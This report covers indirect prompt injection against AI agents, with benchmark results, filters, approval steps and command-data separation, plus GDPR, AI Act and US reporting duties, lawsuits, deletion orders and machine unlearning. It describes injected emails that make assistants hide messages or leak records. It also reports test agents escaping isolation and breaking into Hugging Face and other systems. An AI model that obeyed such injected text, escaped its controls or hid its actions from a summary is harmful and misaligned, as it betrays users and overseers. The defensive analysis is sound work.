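Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 of them, about 3%, succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

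In nearly all of the 41 scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide the attack. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who can adapt over several turns.

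Gray Swan turned the strongest attacks into a benchmark that measures the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a 1.0% chance for that model, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and between 24% and 53% for most other companies' models. On a nearly identical set of attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

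No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in scenarios where the model called tools, which are the closest match to the hospital's assistant. The attack success rate was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through the screen. The hospital can't assume that its own, smaller model would do as well, so it should test that model's resistance to injection after every round of fine-tuning.

A low rate can still be dangerous if an attacker tries often enough. Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt was 0.1%. If an attacker emailed 2,000 hospital staff and each email had that chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

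1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%

This assumes the attempts are independent. Identical emails to the same model would tend to fail together, so the attacker would have to vary the wording to get near that figure.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist as developers learn from it. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on an earlier version of the Gray Swan benchmark. The 4.8% figure came after Gray Swan added new attacks and scenarios, though some other test conditions had also changed.

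Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through practice. Gray Swan trained it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against the new ones. The results for Fable 5.1 varied enormously:

| Setting | Attempts | Success without injection filters | Success with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
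| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through the screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing, with attacks first developed against an older model | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |

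The coding results show that a determined attacker who can practice will usually find an attack that works. But few real attackers can practice on the exact task, and 200 attempts would give defenders many chances to notice.

Much of the weakness in coding came from another safeguard, a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests. When a request triggers the filter, Anthropic's service passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack was on the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A customer that tests only the model named in its contract could miss this weakness.

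Developers' disclosures about prompt injection are also hard to compare. VentureBeat reviewed what four developers disclosed in mid-2026 and found differences that make a quick comparison misleading. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used Shade on 85 recorded agent tasks, warns that Shade was trained against Claude models, so its results for other models should be interpreted with caution.

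Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model from October 2026, appears to resist the attacks in most published tests. PromptArmor, a security company, says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one it knows of with a successful attack on that model. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but one working attack is enough to show that the model isn't immune.

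### Training and filters

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. Those tests use the same automated approach as the training, so the Gray Swan result is probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. Users lose little from this training, because the model can still read any email and use any tool, though it might sometimes ignore instructions it should follow, such as a form's directions for filling it in.

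Filters are separate programs that look for injected instructions in what the model reads, or for suspicious actions it is about to take. Anthropic uses both kinds, so an attacker has to get past two checks. In the coding test, the filters on incoming content cut the stronger attacker's success rate by more than three-quarters.

Some filters stop far more attacks than others. When Anthropic tested browser safeguards on Claude Opus 4.5, an older set reduced the share of attacks that succeeded only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. An attacker can also evade a filter by choosing words it doesn't flag, as EchoLeak shows. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers have easily beaten some defences with a reported attack success rate of zero by adapting to them.

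Filters reduce usefulness when they block harmless messages. If the hospital receives 5,000 outside emails a day and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, staff must review 25 harmless messages a day. That is manageable if someone is assigned to check them, but it is dangerous if an urgent referral goes unread over the weekend.

### Asking a person first

An assistant can ask the user before it sends a message, spends money or deletes something. OpenAI tested a policy telling its models when to ask, using ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions rather than injected commands, so the results reflect mistakes more than attacks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% and unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra already had a lower rate of harmful outcomes, which fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Its rate of leaking data didn't improve, at 4.3%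 without the policy and 4.5% with it.

A policy that relies on the model to enforce it also fails if an attacker gets the model to ignore it. The hospital's software should require approval at step 3, which the model doesn't control. The approval screen should show the real recipient and the full attachment, taken directly from the tool call. If the model writes the description, an injected instruction could make it describe a stolen record as a note about visiting hours.

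Each approval takes time, and people who see dozens of harmless requests a day start to approve them without reading, so confirmation works best for rare, serious actions. For example, a hospital's AI assistant could look up a blood test without asking but would need approval to email anyone outside the hospital.

### Giving the assistant less access

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires, and ETSI applies this rule to AI systems. It limits how much an attacker gains by fooling the model but doesn't change how often the attacker can fool it, so no benchmark gives a success rate for it. If a hospital has 400,000 patient records and a ward has 30 patients, an assistant that can open only the records of the ward's current patients exposes less than one record in 13,000.

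Limiting what an AI assistant's account can read also helps when there is no attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file during a routine review, so it read all the computer's stored settings and exposed working passwords. A filter for injected instructions wouldn't have helped, because there were none. The passwords would have been safe if the assistant's account had been unable to read them.

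Limiting access is inconvenient. A doctor covering another ward at night needs extra access quickly, so the hospital needs a fast way to grant it and to remove it in the morning. The simplest arrangement is for the assistant to use only the doctor's own permissions. Many products instead use one powerful account for everyone because it is easier to set up, which lets a junior clerk's assistant open anything the chief physician's can.

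### Keeping commands and data apart

The strongest defence is to design the system so that text from untrusted sources can't determine which actions it takes. CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. The other extracts information, such as a date, from untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from.

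If a doctor asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the program might fetch the messages, summarise each one and display the result. A paragraph hidden in a message can't add a step that sends a record, because the model that writes the program never receives the paragraph. If the doctor asks the assistant to reply to a message, the software can apply another rule, such as never sending patient data to an address that came from an email.

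On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with a guarantee against unauthorised actions, compared with 84% for the same kind of system without protection. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. Someone also has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, users will again have to approve actions constantly.

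Even with this guarantee, a stranger's text can corrupt the information itself, so the summary could contain a false date or leave out an allergy. CaMeL is also poorly suited to requests such as "Do whatever the attached checklist asks", because it prevents the assistant from taking its steps from a document.

The hospital's drafting tool is a good candidate for this design because its steps hardly vary. The software can fetch one patient's record, have the model draft a letter and save the draft. Because the model has no tools, it can't open a second record or send an email, even if an injected instruction tells it to. An assistant that handles any request from a doctor needs more freedom, so it must rely more on filters, approvals and narrow permissions.

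### Who is responsible for the data?

When the hospital uses a plugin to handle patients' data for its own work, the hospital is normally the controller under the GDPR. The plugin maker's role depends on whether it receives the data and what it does with them:

| Arrangement | Plugin maker's likely role | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital runs the plugin on its own server, and the maker receives no data | Neither controller nor processor | Its own checks on the software and each update |
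| The maker's service handles data only on the hospital's instructions | Processor | A data processing contract with the maker |
| The model supplier includes the plugin in its service | Processor working for another processor | To authorise the supplier's use of the maker, and a supplier contract that passes on the same duties |
| The maker also uses the data for its own purposes, such as improving its products | Controller for that use | A legal basis for sharing the data, which is hard to find for patient records |

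The developer of postmark-mcp would have belonged in the first row if the software had worked as users expected. He became a controller, though an unlawful one, by copying users' emails. They had no contract with him to enforce.

A model supplier that runs the hospital's assistant on its own servers is usually a processor too. If it hires another processor, it remains responsible to the hospital for that company's work. In the United States, HIPAA also requires a hospital to have contracts with most companies that handle patient information for it, and those companies need contracts with their own subcontractors.

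If the email from the patient's "daughter" succeeds, the hospital has to show that its security was appropriate to the risk, including its decision to give one assistant access to mail and records and a way to send messages. The supplier, as a processor, has its own duty of security and must act only on the hospital's instructions. The hospital could argue that the supplier breached the second duty when its service acted on a stranger's email. The supplier would probably reply that the hospital chose the permissions and knew that no model is immune to such attacks. Courts have not yet settled this. If both share responsibility, the patient can claim full compensation from either, and the two can then divide the cost.

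The model provider can make its model more resistant and publish honest test results. The plugin maker can ask for narrow permissions and protect the tokens it stores. But only the hospital knows everything it has connected. The mail and record connectors may each be reasonable products, but their makers may never learn that one assistant uses both.

### What contracts and access reviews should cover

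The GDPR already requires a processing contract to describe the data and the purpose, and to bind the processor to the controller's instructions, to confidentiality and to adequate security. The contract must also cover subcontractors, audits, help with patients' requests and with security failures, and deletion or return of the data when the service ends. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems will also need written agreements with most suppliers of built-in tools.

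A standard contract may miss several things that matter for plugins. The hospital should find out whether the maker keeps the text of tool calls and for how long, where the maker stores its tokens, and how quickly both sides can cancel them. The maker should give notice before a tool gains new abilities or its description changes. The model supplier should disclose when another model may answer in place of the usual one, since the substitute may be easier to attack.

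Permissions can change faster than most organisations review them. A third of the connectors for Claude and ChatGPT changed their permissions within six weeks without warning users, according to the Russian report *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту* (Antipov, 2026). Some changes may have been harmless, but a yearly review would find all of them late. The hospital can set its software to save a copy of each tool's description and permissions and, if either changes, block the tool until someone approves the new version.

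A person still needs to review all the connections every few months, checking who asked for each one, which accounts it can reach and when anyone last used it. The reviewer should remove connections that have no owner and revoke their tokens. The reviewer should then check whether the remaining connections together give any assistant all three parts of the lethal trifecta. A department may have added the last part by accident, for example with a calendar tool that can send invitations to people outside the hospital.

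## What must be reported after a security failure, and what can regulators order?

An organisation in the EU normally has 72 hours to report a stolen or leaking model if the incident puts people at risk by exposing their personal data. The EU's code for the most capable models also gives developers five days to report stolen weights. California, New York and Illinois require a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Regulators can fine the company, restrict its model and sometimes make the company delete it.

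### Three events and who must hear about them

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights. Elsewhere, a hospital's model repeats a patient's details to someone who has no right to them, and a model that a developer is testing breaks into another company's computers. These are the main reporting duties:

| Event | Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | GDPR, Article 33 | The weights contain personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
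| Stolen weights | GDPR, Article 34 | A high risk to people is likely | Without undue delay | The people affected |
| Stolen weights | AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach involving a model with systemic risk | 5 days | AI Office |
| Stolen weights | State frontier laws | The theft causes death or bodily injury | California 15 days; New York and Illinois 72 hours | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's Department of Financial Services; Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general |
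| Leaked patient data | GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Same as for stolen weights | Same as for stolen weights | Data protection authority and, if the risk is high, the patients |
| Leaked patient data | AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | The leak infringes EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and the model has systemic risk | 15 days | AI Office |
| Break-in elsewhere | GDPR, Article 33 | The victim's systems held personal data | 72 hours | The victim's data protection authority |
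| Break-in elsewhere | AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | A serious cyberattack, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 5 days, or 2 days for infrastructure | AI Office |
| Break-in elsewhere | State frontier laws | Loss of control causes death or bodily injury, or a catastrophic risk causes harm | Same as for stolen weights | Same as for stolen weights |

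The hospital group would deal mostly with the GDPR, because it doesn't develop frontier models. It might also have to report a serious break-in under the NIS2 Directive, which requires an early warning within 24 hours. In the United States, HIPAA gives hospitals up to 60 days to tell patients about a breach of their health information. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the hospital must also tell the federal health department within the same period.

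### The GDPR's 72 hours

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The EDPB considers a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The hospital can therefore take a short time to check a suspicious alert, but it couldn't defend leaving the alert unread for a week.

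A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. If a supplier runs the hospital's model and discovers a leak, the hospital's 72 hours normally start when the supplier reports it, so the contract should set a deadline in hours for the supplier's report.

The hospital can send an incomplete report first and add details later. It must keep a record of every breach, including those too minor to report. Under Article 34, it doesn't have to write to patients if encryption made the data unreadable to the thief, or if it has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

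The European Commission's bill to amend the GDPR would extend the current 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and require reports to the authority only for higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Under the bill, a hospital might not have to report the theft of a model that leaks only a few harmless details. The bill would also create a single place to file reports under several EU laws, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

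### When is a stolen model a personal data breach?

The theft of weights is a personal data breach if the weights contain personal data. The hospital group should assume that its fine-tuned weights do, unless its tests show otherwise. It then has to judge the risk to patients, which depends on what someone could extract, how easily, and who has the file. If a thief could recover diagnoses by typing in a patient's name, the group would probably have to notify both the authority and the patients. It would probably not have to notify either if the stolen copy was encrypted and the thief doesn't have the key.

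Stolen weights might reveal a great deal about one patient and nothing about the next, so the hospital can't just look up who is affected, as it could with a stolen database. It still has its own copy of the weights and the original letters, so it can run extraction attacks for every patient in the training set and see whose details come out. This could take longer than 72 hours, so the hospital should send a first report before the tests finish. One failed attack doesn't prove that a patient is safe, because the thief may try others.

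If the weights passed the anonymity test even assuming a thief had them, the theft alone is not a personal data breach. The hospital would still have to find out whether the intruder also took prompts, drafts or logs.

It is unclear whether the original holder must report the theft of a model that counted as anonymous only because outsiders couldn't reach it. No court has decided whether the theft makes such a model personal data for that holder. Reporting within 72 hours would be safer, since a holder that waited for a ruling and lost would have missed the deadline by years.

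A breach can also happen without theft. If someone alters the weights and the model puts false allergies in patients' records, the hospital must report an unauthorised alteration of personal data, even if the weights are anonymous. If the model shows one patient's details to a doctor treating someone else, that disclosure is also a breach, though the risk may be low if the doctor reports it and deletes the draft.

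### What the AI Act counts as a serious incident

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines an incident as serious if it results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

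Under the AI Office's code, "without undue delay" means within the two, five or 15 days shown in the table, or within ten days for a death. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report. The developer must provide updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep its records for at least five years.

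The five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, but the Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity. A developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that a thief who has copied a model but not yet used it has caused none of the listed harms. A regulator might answer that losing control of a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars is serious harm to property, though the developer could reply that it still has the original.

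Even a signatory could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that have already caused one of the listed harms, because the code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. This seems a poor reading, since the code's mention of stolen weights would then have little effect. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the Commission considers cybersecurity breaches to be serious incidents, though the Commission's guidance isn't binding.

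Developers don't have to report near misses, which the code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. But when they report an actual incident, they must include any related near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a debate over whether to make near misses reportable on their own. Such reports could reveal a problem before it hurts anyone, but they would add work for companies and for the officials who read them.

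Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, usually to national authorities and within 15 days. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) points out that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although the main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. It is unclear how much Article 73 can require in the meantime. Once the hospital's own duties begin, it will have to report a serious incident first to the provider and then to the authorities, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, because medical device law already has reporting rules for injuries.

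### The gap in the state laws

Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". California's SB 53 has the same wording. Fischer and Presta describe New York's definition as essentially the same.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York lawmakers passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered theft of weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a developer might have had to report a theft by a criminal group before anyone was hurt. The state later amended the law to bring it closer to California's.

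Requiring reports only after an injury spares the authorities trivial ones, but it also delays reports of the most dangerous thefts. A thief might spend months preparing an attack with a stolen model, and investigators might never link the attack to the theft. By the time the law required a report, it would be too late to warn potential victims.

Two other kinds of critical safety incident could sometimes cover a theft or break-in. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which can be property damage alone. The other is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Neither would cover an ordinary theft that has not yet caused harm.

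When Illinois does require a report, the 72-hour deadline starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports too. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, which should make developers more willing to give details but prevents outsiders from checking them.

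The reporting duty applies to all frontier developers, but Illinois fines only large ones for ignoring it. A large developer could close part of the gap by promising in its safety framework to report every theft of weights. The state could then fine it for breaking that promise.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI made the incident public and told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably didn't cover the July incident, because nobody was hurt and critical infrastructure kept running.

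Whether the break-in must be reported could depend on what the agents accessed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. If those datasets held personal data, the access may have infringed EU data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. An equally skilled break-in that reached only public files might not be reportable, even though it would be just as much evidence of the model's danger.

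The Act may also not apply to a model still in testing and not yet on the EU market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before their release. However, signatories of the code promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". A company that follows the code should therefore report an incident during testing, but the Commission might struggle to fine one that refuses.

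OpenAI's later reports didn't follow a clear pattern. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report to the Commission about a German wiki that the company's agents had taken over, which hardly fits the Act's definition. Hennis notes that under the code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, so it is less risky to report a doubtful case. But OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Commission knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

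Voluntary disclosure has also been slow. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

### Investigations and lawsuits

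The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission has not found that either company broke the AI Act.

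American investigators began by seeking records. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve everything related to Hugging Face and said OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August and California on 30 September, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presents the claim that the model lacked adequate safeguards as the coalition's view, not as established fact.

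California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

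Apart from the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in August that its experimental models had bypassed controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems. No court has decided whether OpenAI's safeguards were unlawfully weak or its public statements were deceptive.

California's claims rest on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community's shared rights. Both are much older than the state's AI law, SB 53, and neither requires the kind of injury that SB 53 does. They also let the state seek more: a court order to change how OpenAI works, repayment of money and the surrender of profits. The state also wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be at most $400,000, but it would be far higher if the court counted every customer who was misled.

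The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). These demands show what the agency is investigating, but they aren't findings.

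Criminal law is poorly suited to these incidents. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta point out that there may be no such person when an AI agent acts by itself.

### Fines and limits on sales

Under the GDPR, a company that breaks the rules on security or breach reports can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits double if it breaks the GDPR's basic principles or ignores an authority's order. Confidentiality is one of those principles, so serious security failures can fall under the higher limits. An authority can also order a company to tell the people affected about a breach, or ban it from using the data.

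The AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models also applies if they ignore the Commission's information requests or give misleading answers. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw it from the EU market. For a popular model, losing the European market for a few months could easily cost more than the fine. Withdrawing a model has no effect on stolen copies and little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

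The Hugging Face break-in took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. OpenAI could therefore argue that a fine for the break-in would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining OpenAI over anything it failed to do after that date.

### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has repeatedly made companies delete models and algorithms that they built with improperly obtained or retained data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data for political profiling, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Several settlements followed:

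| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | It misled users of its photo app about face recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | The photos it should have deleted, and models it had developed with users' photos |
| WW International, 2022 | Its weight-loss app collected children's data without their parents' consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
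| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | Customers' images and any models derived from them |
| Avast, 2024 | It sold customers' browsing data after promising to protect their privacy | The browsing data it had transferred to a subsidiary, and algorithms derived from it |

Deletion takes away what the company gained from the data. A fine alone might not, because a company could pay it and keep a profitable model. Deletion also ends the risk that someone will extract the data from that company's copies.

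These cases are a limited guide to what would happen to a frontier model. The four companies in the table settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that contested it. The models were also fairly cheap to replace. A judge might hesitate to order the destruction of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars if only a small part of its training data was unlawful.

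The cases also concerned how companies obtained, kept or used data, not how well they guarded their weights. If a company lawfully trains a model and then lets a thief copy it, deleting the company's copy wouldn't undo the theft. An order to improve security would make more sense.

In Europe, the EDPB's December 2024 opinion confirms that data protection authorities can order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model, but they must act proportionately. An authority should first consider milder measures, such as a fine, a temporary ban or deletion of the unlawful part of the dataset. It can also consider whether the developer could correct the problem by retraining.

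### Can anyone still use an unlawfully trained model?

The EDPB's opinion describes three scenarios. In the first, a developer unlawfully trains a model that retains personal data, and the same developer then uses the model. That use may need a separate legal basis, and authorities must decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects whether the use is lawful. For instance, if the developer relies on a legitimate interest, the unlawful training can count against the developer when an authority weighs that interest against people's rights.

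In the second scenario, another organisation uses the model, which still contains personal data. That organisation has to make an appropriate check that the developer trained it lawfully. The hospital group would be in this position if its base model had memorised people's details. The group should ask where the data came from and find out whether a court or authority has ruled against the developer. The EDPB expects more checking when the model poses greater risks to people, but it doesn't expect every customer to repeat a regulator's investigation.

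In the third scenario, the developer trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it. If the developer can prove that using the model involves no personal data from training, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use, and the unlawful training doesn't make that use unlawful. The authority can still punish the developer for the training.

Deleting a model protects nobody's privacy if the model is truly anonymous. Critics could fairly object that the third scenario lets a developer profit from unlawful data, but a fine can deal with the profit. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to show that they have removed personal data from a finished model.

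### Can machine unlearning replace deletion?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never learned from certain data. The reliable method is to delete the model and train a new one without that data. The hospital can do this easily because QLoRA left the base model unchanged. It can delete the small file of additional weights, remove one patient's letters from the training data and fine-tune again. Renting two H100 chips for a month at $2 an hour each would cost about $2,900, whereas repeating the training of Grok 4 would cost about $490 million.

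Developers of large models would therefore prefer to edit the existing weights. A common approach continues the training with a new measure of error:

L = L_keep − λ × L_forget

L_forget is the model's error on the text to remove, L_keep is its error on text it should still handle well, and λ sets the balance between them. Training reduces L, which makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text and is meant to preserve its performance on the rest.

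The first careful tests were discouraging. Maini and colleagues (2024) trained models on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to make them forget some of the authors. None of the methods they tested made the models behave as if they had never seen those authors. Shi and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on news articles and books. Most reduced the model's ability to repeat the text, but only one avoided severe leaks about which texts had been in the training data. Membership inference can still work, for example, when a model becomes suspiciously bad at predicting a text it was trained to forget.

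Information that seems to have been removed from a model can also return when the model is compressed. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, but 83% after compression to four bits per weight. People routinely compress models this way to save memory, so the hospital could accidentally undo a developer's unlearning.

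Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether an attacker could recover unlearned facts by fine-tuning a model on other facts from the same set. This restored 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. The attacker didn't need to know the facts they recovered, which suggests that the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the information instead of removing it.

A newer method does better. Lee and colleagues (2025) first made a model unlearn a skill, then used its answers to train a partly scrambled copy of it. Distillation works here because the copy learns only what the first model still shows. On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning the skill about as well as a model trained from scratch without it, and took 60 to 80% as much computing. Those experiments removed broad skills, so a developer would have to test separately whether the method can remove one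 patient's history from a commercial model.

These results matter most when outsiders can get the weights. Unlearning may stop a hosted chatbot from repeating a phone number, because its users can neither compress nor fine-tune the model. If the weights are public or stolen, anyone who has them can try both, so the developer could hardly claim that the chance of recovering the number was insignificant. Unlearning is also unlikely to satisfy an FTC order to delete every model derived from certain data, because the edited model is still derived from that data.
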